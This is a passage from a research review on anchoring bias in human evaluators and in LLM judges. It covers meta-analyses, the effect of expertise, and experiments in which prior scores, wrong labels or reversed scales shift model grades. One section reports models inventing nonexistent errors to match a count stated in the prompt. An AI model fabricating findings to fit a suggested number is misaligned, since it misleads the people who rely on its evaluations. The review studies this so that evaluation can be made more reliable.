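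Some reviewers were also easier to influence than others. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and more so in fields dominated by men, although all the reviewers were anonymous. Very highly cited researchers changed theirs 24% less often than others. If a committee averages the revised scores, reviewers who keep their original scores have more than an equal share of influence on the result.

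The experiment used real experts and real proposals, but Teplitskiy and colleagues based the actual awards on the initial scores so that the artificial ones couldn't affect anyone's funding. We therefore don't know whether awards based on the revised scores would have gone to worse projects. The 47% figure measures how often reviewers changed their scores, not by how much, so it can't be compared directly with the anchoring indexes or effect sizes from the laboratory.

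The same gap appears across research on peer review. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews the published randomised experiments run within the working review systems of journals, conferences and funding agencies. Changes to these systems often altered what reviewers did, and sometimes altered scores and decisions, but the evidence that they improved judgment was less clear. Boudreau also concludes that peer review seems more dependable at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. A colleague's mistaken score may therefore do the most damage near the top of the list, where a small change can decide which proposals get funded.

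## Pooled studies, and whether expertise protects

Suggested numbers influenced most of the jurors, judges and auditors in these experiments, but by very different amounts. A meta-analysis combines many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, to estimate an average effect and what changes it. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from many kinds of judgment. On average, people who saw a high anchor gave answers 0.825 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884).

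The average is precise but a poor guide to any particular evaluation. Schley and Weingarten estimate that about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

### Conditions that weaken anchoring

Schley and Weingarten found weaker anchoring, or none, when the number was random, when people saw it without having to compare it with the answer, and when it measured something else, such as a height before a question about width. The effect was also smaller when researchers paid for accuracy, tried to counteract the bias, or told people whether the answer lay above or below the anchor. But researchers who paid for accuracy may also have asked different questions or recruited different people, so a pooled comparison can't prove that payment reduced the effect.

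*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested such conditions directly in a preregistered study of 1,968 people. Attempts to counteract the bias again reduced it, as did anchors that were less informative about the answer. More extreme anchors and cognitive load (having something else to think about at the same time) strengthened it. Paying people or telling them which side of the anchor the answer was on had little or no effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that presented both projects, also notes the disagreement about incentives.

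The direct test is better evidence of cause, although it could have missed a modest effect or offered too little money. *Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) pooled 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found no discernible effect of financial incentives, which gives the direct test some support. Higher stakes alone are therefore unlikely to protect an evaluator.

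The metastudy's results fit the theory of insufficient adjustment better than the theory of selective accessibility. They also fit a "noise" account, in which a number has more influence on people who are less certain of their own estimates. That account is close to the earlier formula for how much weight a suggestion deserves. The effect of cognitive load is harder to reconcile with the preregistered experiments in which time limits made no difference. Perhaps attention matters more than time, since a distraction can disrupt thinking even without a deadline.

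### Legal studies and the results that never appeared

The legal meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues covers 29 studies and 8,549 people. Its main results, as effect sizes (*d*), are:

| | Anchor against no anchor | High anchor against low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| After correction for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople, uncorrected | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Professionals, uncorrected | 0.49 | 0.84 |

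Publication bias arises because journals prefer significant results and researchers often don't write up nonsignificant ones. A study with 20 people in each group needs an observed *d* of about 0.64 to reach significance, so if the true effect is 0.4, the small studies that get published will mostly exaggerate it.

Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for publication bias with the trim-and-fill method. If researchers published everything, the results of small studies would scatter widely but evenly around the average. When small studies with weak effects seem to be missing, the method adds mirror images of the small studies with strong effects and recalculates the average. It added 14 results to each group of studies and reduced both averages by about a third.

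The corrected figures are rough. Trim-and-fill can't establish whether any studies were withheld, and such methods work badly when the true effect varies from study to study, as it does here. Small studies might also find larger effects because they used stronger anchors. In studies with a control group, the unpublished effects that the team collected were larger than the published ones (0.73 against 0.54), but there were only ten of them, too few to show whether publication bias inflated the published figures. Schley and Weingarten also found extensive publication bias in the wider literature, though the effect remained large after they corrected for it.

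A limited scale, such as a prison term with a legal maximum or a mark out of five, does not guarantee protection against anchoring. Limits should help if jurors follow suggested numbers because dollars have no upper limit, but the legal studies found no significant difference between limited and unlimited scales. The average effect was larger on limited scales in studies with a control group (0.79 against 0.54) and smaller in studies that compared high with low anchors (0.75 against 1.07).

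The other prediction is that short written cases exaggerate the effect because the number stands out more. In studies with a control group, the effect was somewhat smaller with longer case files (0.43) than with short ones (0.55). It was largest with audio or video recordings (1.10), but that figure comes from only ten results and is very uncertain. In studies that compared high with low anchors, the format made almost no difference. Richer evidence may weaken anchoring a little, but these studies give no reason to expect anchoring to disappear in a real trial.

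Extreme anchors had weaker effects in the legal studies but stronger ones in the metastudy. In the legal studies with a control group, the average *d* was 0.59 for medium anchors and 0.19 for the highest, though the highest group had only five results and the difference was not significant. A lawyer who demands an absurd sum can lose credibility, which may matter less when the anchor is a number in a quiz.

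### Professionals compared with laypeople

Professionals were swayed slightly less than laypeople in both kinds of legal study, but neither difference was significant (*p* = 0.30 and 0.54). The comparison is also indirect, because the two groups mostly took part in different experiments with different cases. Bystranowski and colleagues counted 244 law students among the 2,177 professionals, which could have hidden some of the benefit of experience.

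An anchor's effect can depend much more on the case than on the evaluator's profession. In experiments by Franck and colleagues with international arbitrators, who decide disputes between investors and states, the effect of a high anchor compared with a low one was 1.75 in one experiment and 0.03 in one comparison from another.

In *The Anchoring Effect* (2019), a dissertation that pools 84 results, Townson concludes the opposite, that expertise makes anchoring worse. The average correlation between anchor and answer was 0.50 in 14 studies of experts and 0.38 in 50 studies of amateurs. In law, it was 0.44 for experts and 0.36 for amateurs.

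This conclusion depends heavily on a few studies. One study of 191 experts found a correlation of 0.73, the highest of the 14 expert studies, and without it the expert average falls to about 0.43. In law, seven of the eight expert studies came from Englich and collaborators. The expert studies were also smaller, averaging about 50 participants, compared with about 154 in the amateur studies. If small studies exaggerate the effect, this difference would make experts look more suggestible. Townson calculated that it would take 253 unseen studies with no effect to reduce the overall correlation to 0.10. Anchoring is therefore unlikely to be an illusion, but the calculation does not correct for the difference in study size between experts and amateurs.

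Studies that test both experts and amateurs are more informative. In Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiments on house prices, which Townson includes, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.52 for estate agents and 0.64 and 0.60 for students. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In work by Kaustia and colleagues, however, the correlation was 0.27 for finance professionals and 0.63 for amateurs. Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006) pooled negotiation experiments and also found "some—but only some—support" for the idea that experience protects people. The review *A Guide to the Literature on Anchoring* describes the effect as "resistant to expertise", which is fair on average but not for every profession.

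### Knowing the field and knowing the answer

An expert can know a field well without knowing the quantity being estimated. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which auditors estimated how many companies in every thousand had management fraud. Auditors who first considered whether the number was above 10 estimated 16.5 on average, while those who first considered whether it was above 200 estimated 43.1. The anchoring index is (43.1 − 16.5) / (200 − 10), or 0.14. Auditors know a lot about fraud, but they have little chance to learn how common it is because successful fraud stays hidden.

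Knowledge of the subject does seem to help. In the metastudy, people who rated their own knowledge of the subject higher showed less anchoring. This is only a correlation with self-rated knowledge, but it agrees with the field records from Maryland and Taiwan, where suggested numbers had less effect in familiar types of case or on more experienced judges. Experience did not protect the German judges who read the rape case. Perhaps practice helps when it gives people a reliable number of their own, and sentencing often doesn't, because a judge can pass hundreds of sentences without finding out whether any of them was right.

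Existing tests probably can't identify people who resist anchors, which makes it hard to select them as judges. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 estimates and found that most tests of individual susceptibility have very low reliability, so a person's score on one set of questions is a poor guide to their score on another. Where reliability was acceptable, it was doubtful whether the scores measured susceptibility at all.

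Low reliability also helps to explain why studies of intelligence and personality contradict each other. Random error in two measures shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and susceptibility to anchoring is −0.40. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.8 and the anchoring test only 0.2, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of −0.16. A small study could easily miss a correlation that weak or find one in the other direction. Anchoring can still have a strong effect on a group, because averaging over many people cancels much of the error. But an employer can't use a short quiz to select evaluators who are immune to anchoring.

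### Framing and political loyalties

Resistance to one bias doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges on five common errors. The judges appeared somewhat less susceptible than laypeople to framing and to the inverse fallacy, which is mistaking the probability of the evidence given guilt for the probability of guilt given the evidence. They showed no such advantage on anchoring, hindsight bias or egocentric bias, and all five errors significantly affected their decisions.

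Even the claim that judges resist framing therefore needs qualification. In an experiment that changed only the unit of the sentence, judges who sentenced a killer in months gave him about four years less than judges who sentenced the same killer in years. Legal training may help judges notice that two descriptions of a choice are equivalent, but a judge who sees only one description can't compare them.

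The strongest evidence that professional judgment protects people comes from an experiment on politics. Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 800 members of the public, and groups of lawyers and law students. In one, people had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that the containers were for immigrants crossing the border illegally, and the rest read that they were for construction workers building a border fence. This detail doesn't affect whether a container is debris, but it gives people with different values a reason to want different verdicts.

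In the other problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that the law prohibited this. The question was whether his ignorance of the law was a defence. In one version the centre provided information about abortion, and in the other it counselled women against abortion. Kahan and colleagues report that members of the public with opposing values were almost equally likely to find a violation in the first version (52% and 53%) but diverged in the second.

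The judges' and lawyers' answers to the legal problems did not vary with their values in this way, but the law students' answers did, almost as much as the public's. The judges did have political views, since they were as divided as the public over risks such as climate change and legal marijuana, but they kept those views out of their legal reasoning. Kahan and colleagues had called this possibility "domain-specific immunity". They suggest that lawyers learn from many cases to recognise which facts matter to a legal question, much as a chess player learns to recognise a strong position.

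General reasoning ability is a less likely explanation. A sample of state judges averaged 1.23 correct answers on a three-question test of reflective thinking, compared with about 0.65 for the public. But Kahan and colleagues cite studies in which the most reflective people were also the most politically divided, presumably because they were better at finding arguments for their own side.

Redding and Reppucci's older study of judges and law students is partly consistent with this. Participants considered research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Political views affected whether law students thought a court should admit the research as evidence, but did not affect the judges' answers. Political views were related to both groups' answers about whether the research should decide if the death penalty was constitutional. That question depends partly on moral values, so the judges' disagreement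 is not necessarily bias.

Together, these results suggest that legal expertise protects best when the law clearly makes something irrelevant and the judge can answer the question without it. A judge can decide whether a container is debris without thinking about immigration. Someone setting damages for pain also knows that certain numbers are irrelevant, but still doesn't know the right amount. This is an inference from separate experiments, since nobody has given the same judges a political cue and an irrelevant number in the same case. Kahan's judges also had no client, unlike the forensic experts whose scores favoured the side that had hired them.

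### When following a number improves a judgment

It is sometimes reasonable to let a suggested number influence a judgment. Orr and Guthrie point out that a house buyer can reasonably rely on the asking price, because it usually contains information about the market. The difficulty is giving it the right amount of weight.

An extension of that formula shows when following a number helps. Suppose an evaluator who is right on average, with error variance *s*², moves a fraction *w* of the way toward a suggestion with independent error variance *t*² and an average exaggeration of *b*. The expected squared error is

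(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²(*t*² + *b*²).

This is smaller than the evaluator's original error, *s*², whenever *w* is below 2*s*² / (*s*² + *t*² + *b*²). If the suggestion is unbiased and as precise as the evaluator, any move that stops short of the suggestion improves accuracy. If it is equally precise but exaggerates by three times the evaluator's typical error, only moves of less than 18% of the distance help. Moving a third of the way would increase the expected squared error by more than half.

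Shu (2018), in *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, tried to use anchoring to improve hiring judgments. People often ignore statistical formulas when they choose employees, even though formulas usually predict performance at least as well as human judgment. Shu showed participants a prediction for each candidate before they made their own. The prediction came from a simple formula that weighted all the information about the candidate equally. Participants who saw these predictions made more consistent and more accurate judgments than those who did not.

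More precise predictions influenced participants more strongly, but this did not always improve accuracy. The stronger influence helped participants who had not found a better way to weigh the information than the formula's equal weights, while those who had found one did better when they moved away from the prediction. When the predictions were precise, participants who believed they came from an expert were less accurate than those who believed they came from a statistical formula.

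Participants with more experience of selecting employees moved less toward the formula's predictions. This helped only those who could do better than the formula, though it would count as protection in a study where the suggested numbers were random.

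## Experiments that show LLM judges an earlier or suggested score

A language model can grade the same text hundreds of times without remembering its earlier grades, which no human examiner can do. Researchers can therefore add an earlier score to the prompt and see how the grade changes, without having to compare different people.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had LLM judges grade 20 texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the texts to be "competent but not exceptional". The wording of each text stayed the same across three versions of the grading prompt. The plain version contained the task, the text and the rubric. The revision version added a note that the text was a revision. The prior-score version had the note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random score below the 4.0 needed for acceptance.

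Eight models graded every text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the prior-score prompt with the plain one.

| Judge | Change in average score (0–5) | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
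| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though for Llama-3.3-70B it was too small to matter. Claude's drop was the largest but also varied the most across texts, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.14 points. Among the Llama models, resistance did not consistently increase with size, since the smallest model's scores moved most and the middle one's least. Temperature made no clear difference.

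A small change in score can change many decisions if many texts are close to the pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell more than DeepSeek-R1's. In a revision loop, one unfairly low score could therefore help cause the next.

The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code review. Human experts seemed less biased when the answer was easier to check, but that doesn't explain this difference well, because factual answers are also checkable and had the largest drop.

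Many of the texts scored close to 5 with the plain prompt, so perhaps any disturbance could only lower their scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked at the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 with the plain prompt. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average across all 60 fell by 0.23 points, so the upper limit of the scale can't be the whole explanation.

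### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

Prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9 all lowered GPT-4.1's verdict on the creative-writing text described earlier by about the same amount. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this pattern "threshold-like" because the verdict drops once the metadata appears, and the value of the prior score makes little difference. If the judge had moved some fraction of the way toward the prior score, a 1.0 would have lowered its verdict more than a 3.9. The revision note alone lowered the verdict by 0.20 points, less than a third of the full drop of 0.64.

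They had picked this text because the effect on it was strong, so it can't show how common the pattern is. When they repeated the test on three Llama models, only Llama-3.2-3B showed the pattern, and it was weaker. The two larger models hardly reacted to the metadata, so there was little reaction for the size of the number to change.

GPT-4.1 did respond to the size of the prior score when it judged a summary about relativity, which the researchers used to test remedies. Each extra point in the prior score raised its verdict by about 0.27 points. A straight line fitted to the results gives a verdict of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9, compared with 4.25 for the plain prompt. A judge that always moved a quarter of the way toward the prior score would produce nearly the same figures. GPT-4.1 therefore showed ordinary anchoring here and an almost flat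 response on the other text, so the threshold pattern is not a general rule even for this model.

Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test prior scores above 4.0 because accepted texts don't return for revision. Testing them would have helped show whether GPT-4.1 was reacting to the news that an earlier version had failed, since in that case a prior score above 4.0 should not have lowered its verdict. The experiment also doesn't show whether an interested party could raise a mark by adding a high score to the prompt.

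The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the prior-score prompt included an attempt number and a differently arranged block of metadata, either of which could have contributed to the drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these influences would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. They also used only one text for each task, so the results may not hold for other texts.

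### Wrong labels in a compliance system

In their second experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues at Infobip, a messaging company, used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 mistakes when the prompt included no metadata, and 11.3% when it included the classifier's wrong label. The revision note alone made almost no difference (23.0%). But GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's exact mistake 66% of the time without seeing the label and 82% of the time after seeing it, so most of the agreement between the two models was not due to the label.

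For the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label chosen at random. Its accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with one. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label on 17.

These results are strong evidence that a wrong label causes errors, but they don't show that GPT-4.1 would generally do better without earlier labels. On its own, GPT-4.1 labeled 215 of the 441 messages correctly (49%), almost the same as the classifier's 50%. A second opinion as good as your own normally deserves some weight, though less when you both tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 made about 23 fewer corrections when it was shown the classifier's labels. Correct labels on the other 219 messages might have offset some of that loss, but the experiment never supplied a correct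 label.

### Reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. The first was an instruction to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, a form of step-by-step ("chain-of-thought") reasoning. The second was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The table gives the results for the summary about relativity and for the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly.

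| Prompt | Summary score, no metadata | Summary score, prior score shown | Message accuracy, no label | Message accuracy, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the warning reduced the drop in the summary's score. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points, but only because GPT-4.1 gave the summary a higher score when there was no metadata. Its score with the metadata hardly changed. The warning raised the scores in both conditions and left the drop at 0.46, so the scores with metadata alone would have made it look as if the warning had fixed half of the problem. The warning did stop the size of the prior score from mattering, which suggests that a warning can cancel the effect of a number without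 cancelling the effect of whatever else the metadata implies.

The warning worked better on the messages. With it, accuracy did not fall when the prompt included a wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts switched to that label. But the warning only partly helped on the classifier's mistakes, where the correction rate still fell from 29.7% to 22.5% when the wrong label was present. The results for step-by-step reasoning were too uncertain to show whether it helped with the messages.

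These results all come from one model, one summary and one company's messages. Deleting the metadata is simpler where the software allows it.

### Numbers that the prompt states as fact

A judge can treat a prior score as a hint or ignore it. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested a much more forceful suggestion. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven errors. Yang's prompts stated that the text had "exactly" a certain number of errors, which was either two more or two fewer than the true number.

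The high and low claims differed by four errors. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the number of errors they reported by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82% to 94% of the difference. By contrast, GPT-4.1's response on the creative-writing text was flat. The four models' behavior is closer to following instructions than to anchoring in the usual sense, because a model that reads "exactly six errors" may treat finding six as part of the task. Yang says the experiment can't distinguish between anchoring, imitation and following instructions.

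Models sometimes invented errors to reach the number in the prompt. GPT-4o found one real error in a passage with four. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones, including four spaces that weren't there. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its list from 11 errors to two when the prompt gave a low number.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed their counts by only about 0.2 errors. Both models reported too few errors whatever claim the prompt contained, so the small change isn't clear evidence of better judgment.

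In a follow-up with 83 passages, Yang put the true number of errors in the prompt. A score based only on the count rose by 0.22 on average, while a score that checked whether the models had made the right corrections rose by 0.04. In tests of LLM judges, agreement with human markers can therefore rise a lot because the prompt contains part of the markers' answer, even if the judge reads the text little better.

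### Suggested prices

Pricing experiments have also found large differences between models. In a small test, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found that an irrelevant number influenced GPT-4o (anchoring index 13%) and GPT-4.5 (6%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar gave the same answer every time. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate with each other and told the sellers to use anchoring. They found that anchoring influenced the models much as it influences people, though reasoning models were less susceptible.

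The timing of a suggestion may matter more than its content. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) tested Claude and ChatGPT with a suggested price and then asked, "Are you sure?" The question often made Claude drop its own recommendation and adopt the suggested price, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised its answer more cautiously. Auditors who made their own estimate before hearing what management wanted were also influenced by it. Having an LLM judge commit to a score first may therefore help little if an interested party can still reply to it.

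### Knowing the answer, and newer models

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that the same model can ignore an anchor completely or copy it, depending on whether it has other information to use. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model's answers nearly matched the number in the prompt. Copying may have been sensible, since the prompt contained no other information about these quantities.

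Grading an essay falls between these extremes. The judge has the whole essay to go on but no correct mark to recall. This makes it hard to apply results from factual questions, which most tests on newer models use.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested whether models follow a number even when the prompt describes it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. Qwen3-8B followed it almost completely, with an anchoring index of about 0.95. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But in a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew too many of the answers for a formal anchoring test to be worthwhile. The low scores may therefore reflect knowledge of the answers as much as resistance to the suggested number.

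Another part of the study, closer to what a judge does, had the models estimate how likely it was that one of two everyday options was better for a person. Telling them that one option was a randomly chosen default often had little effect, but telling them that an independent adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended that option moved every model's estimates by more than five percentage points. This is a reasonable way to respond, but it means that a model that resists numbers labelled as random may still be swayed by a leftover score, which looks like an informed opinion. *AnchorBench* (2026), a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and places them in different parts of the prompt.

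Kapetanovic and colleagues tested judges older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so we shouldn't apply their exact figures to current models. We also can't assume that an earlier mark no longer sways the newer models, because they were tested on factual questions with clearly labelled random numbers, not on essays with a believable earlier mark.

Older models show how little a good result on one task can guarantee. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested 11 models on up to 100 questions, some with a relevant anchor and some with an irrelevant number from a slot machine. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect was:

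| Model | Questions anchored |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 22.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B, the one judge with no detectable drop in the grading experiment, was anchored on more than a third of these questions. The two reasoning models did best, but DeepSeek-R1 was barely ahead of GPT-4o, and the scores it gave in the grading experiment still dropped by 0.27 points. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study by Lou and Sun, also found that step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore a hint did not fully remove the effect.

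The percentages for the slot-machine questions need some caution because the study counted any sufficiently large and statistically significant change, whether the answer moved toward the number or away from it. Its measure of the size of a change also grows when a model's answers vary a lot, which may make the smallest models look more suggestible than they are.

### What happens inside the model

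A model's probabilities for possible scores can be more informative than the score it returns. On the creative-writing text, a prior score moved nearly all of GPT-4.1's probability from "5" to "4". The average score fell by much less than a point only because the model could add decimals after the 4.

*Anchors in the Machine* used probabilities to estimate how much of a shift the anchor itself caused. It divided the prompt into fields, calculated the model's probabilities with different combinations of fields present, and averaged the difference that the anchor field made. Anchors mostly moved the probabilities of six open models in the expected direction, but by very different amounts. The same method could help separate the effect of a prior score from that of an attempt number.

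Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model involved in anchoring. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes numbers called activations to the next. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied activations affect it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* used this technique and found that anchoring was most visible in the early layers, although the words containing the anchor had less influence than the researchers had expected. The researchers think reasoning helps because it gives the model other information to use before it answers.

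Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the connections between a model's components. They gave four models 100 estimation questions, each with nine possible answers. A sentence about a slot machine supplied a low or high number, and the control prompt replaced that number with X's of the same token length. This is a cleaner comparison than leaving the sentence out, because only the number changes.

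The models were the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions, which have extra training to follow requests. Low anchors lowered the models' estimates, and high anchors raised them.

Owusu and colleagues then ranked the connections by how much they contributed to the anchor's advantage over the correct answer. They kept the top-ranked connections as they were in the control run and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run. If the correct answer regained its lead, those connections must have carried much of the anchor's influence. Keeping small sets of connections was enough to recover most of the lost lead.

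Low and high anchors affected the models through largely the same pathways. About two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections identified with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. A remedy that weakened these pathways might therefore protect a model from suggestions in both directions. But most of the important connections were in earlier layers in the Llama models and in middle and later layers in the Qwen models, so the previous finding about shallow layers doesn't hold for every model.

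Training can change which connections matter. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the gap, but the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% when the researchers tried them in the base model. Developers who repaired one version would need to test the repair again after further training. The experiment covered only fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the pathways could differ in a large model that writes feedback on an essay.

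A model's confidence seems to partly explain whether an anchor changes its answer. Owusu and colleagues describe earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while less confident models were susceptible even when accurate. People are similarly more influenced by a number when they are unsure of their own estimates. Confidence would also explain why anchors didn't change gpt-oss-120B's answers about facts it had learned.

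But high confidence doesn't reliably protect a judge from a suggested score. GPT-4.1 was almost certain that the creative-writing text deserved a 5, yet it abandoned that score completely when the prompt contained a low prior score. Unlike a slot machine's number, which has no bearing on a fact the model knows, a low mark from an earlier evaluation is a reason to doubt that an essay deserves a 5.

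## Experiments that change the criteria given to LLM judges

An LLM judge can work without an earlier score, but it needs criteria, which somebody has to choose, word and number. The simplest experiments change only the numbering, which should not affect the verdict.

### Turning the scale upside down

On most five-point scales, 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent, and kept the criteria the same. A judge that follows the level descriptions should give an excellent text a 1 on the reversed scale. To compare the two versions, the researchers converted each reversed score *s* back to the usual scale with 6 − *s*, which turns a 1 into a 5.

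The two scores won't always match, because LLM judges vary a little even at temperature 0. Each judge therefore also scored everything a second time on the standard scale, which showed how often it repeated itself. The effect of the reversal is

deficit = (share of identical scores in two standard runs) − (share of identical scores in a standard run and a reversed run).

The table shows four of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that the judges scored for coherence, relevance and consistency with the source.

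| Judge | Same score twice, standard scale | Same score across directions | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 0.027 |

The reversal affected Gemma more than GPT-5.4, even though their scores agreed across directions about equally often. Gemma almost always gives the same score when nothing changes, so the reversal must have caused most of its disagreements. Its deficit of 0.169 means that about one judgment in six changed beyond its normal variation. GPT-5.4 is less consistent even when nothing changes, and the reversal added little to that variation.

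The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above 0.02, the margin that Kim and colleagues treat as meaningful, in 30. Larger models did not necessarily have smaller deficits. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks. Reversing the scale also changed which system two of the seven judges ranked first on BiGGen Bench.

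A deficit doesn't measure how far the scores moved, because a one-point change counts as much as a four-point change. A deficit could also have several causes. A judge might apply the scale in the wrong direction on some texts, or it might tend to write "4", which means good on one scale and poor on the other. Reversed scales might also make judges erratic because they are unfamiliar, but this explains little of GPT-4o-mini's deficit. In a check on 1,413 of its judgments, two reversed runs agreed 86.6% of the time, compared with 90.2% for two standard runs and 65.0% for one of each.

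The experiment included no human graders. The closest human result comes from the experiment in which judges sentenced in either months or years, but people might cope better with a reversed scale than LLM judges do.

Six of the seven judges were most affected on coherence or relevance and least affected on consistency, which a judge can check against the source. Forensic experts similarly showed less allegiance on the more standardised instrument. But Kim and colleagues only hypothesise that judges are swayed less on qualities they can check, and not all their results fit. Safety was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen Bench even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

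### Averaging both directions

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to score each text in both directions, convert the reversed score back to the original scale and average the two. The average agreed with human ratings better than a single standard run did in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On three benchmarks that test whether the judge gives the better of two responses a higher score, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations.

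However, averaging any two runs can reduce random error, so the fairer comparison is with two runs in the same direction. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for four judges on five benchmarks. Across the 20 combinations, mixing directions never clearly beat both two standard runs and two reversed runs. For Gemma on RewardBench, a benchmark of response quality and safety, mixing beat two standard runs by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, so most of the benefit there apparently came from the reversed scale.

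Averaging also fully removes bias only if the two errors are equal and opposite. If a judge is 0.4 points too generous on the standard scale and 0.1 too harsh on the reversed one, the average is still 0.15 too generous. Averaging is useful mainly because nobody has to choose a scale direction, and because a text whose two scores differ widely is a good candidate for human review.

### Order, labels and neighbouring criteria

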